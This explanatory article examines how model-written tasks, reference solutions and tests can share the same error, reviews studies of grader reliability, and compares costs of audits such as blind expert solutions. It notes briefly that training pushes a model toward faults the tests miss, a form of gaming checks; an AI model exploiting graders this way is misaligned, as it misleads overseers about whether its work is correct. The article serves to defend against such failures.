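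When one model writes the instructions, the reference solution and the tests, it can make the same mistake in the solution and the tests, and checks that compare the two will miss it. Suppose the model treats "second-largest distinct number" as the second number in the sorted list. For the list 9, 9, 7, its reference program returns 9 and its test expects 9, though the correct answer is 7. The reference passes, while an empty file and broken versions of the reference fail, as they should. But the grader rejects every correct program. If the model in training makes the same mistake, it will pass often, so the task won't look suspiciously hard. An expert who solves the task from the instructions alone would expose the error on her first attempt.

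*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) warns that graders for generated office tasks can accept outputs that agree with each other but are wrong. The researchers tied each grader to a recorded correct run, then altered values in the run to test whether the grader detected the changes. The median score was 0.64, and 90 of 417 candidate tasks fell below the pass mark.

It is harder to say how often graders share the blind spots of the model in training. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed faults in human-written programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. This is partly reassuring, because the programs in a training run come from a model. But training pushes the model towards faults that the tests miss, so its later mistakes may not be typical of model-written programs.

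A total ban on chatbots would be as hard to enforce for tasks and graders as it is for labels. A buyer could instead require that a person or a trusted program produce the expected answers, and that someone who hasn't seen those answers solve a sample of the tasks. Auditing with a model from another developer should also help, though the overlap among Tu and colleagues' five models suggests it won't catch everything.

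### What the checks cost

| Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Five models compare the task files (Tu and colleagues) | $0.29 per task |
| Added tests, including mutation testing (*SWE-ABS*) | $5 per task in which they caught a wrong pass |
| Audit of a few attempts per task, with shared tests (Yao and colleagues) | $1.40 per passing attempt |
| Full audit of every passing attempt (Yao and colleagues) | $9 per passing attempt |
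| Engineers' review of flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro | Two hours per task |

The figures for model audits leave out the time people spend checking the findings. Barber and Denain heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize has an interest in persuading buyers that cheap tasks are wasteful, but even half its estimate would be far more than most of these checks cost.

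Unlike the other checks, reading every success does not carry over. If a task produced 1,000 passing attempts in training, auditing them all at $9 each would cost $9,000, so the buyer has to read a sample.

A blind solution is expensive but can still save money. An expert who earns $75 an hour and needs four hours costs $300. If each task uses $2,400 of computing in training, the check breaks even when one in eight of the tasks checked is worthless and is kept out of training, not counting any harm those tasks would do to the model. If a batch has fewer faults, the buyer could run the cheaper checks on every task and save blind solutions for the tasks that models almost never solve.
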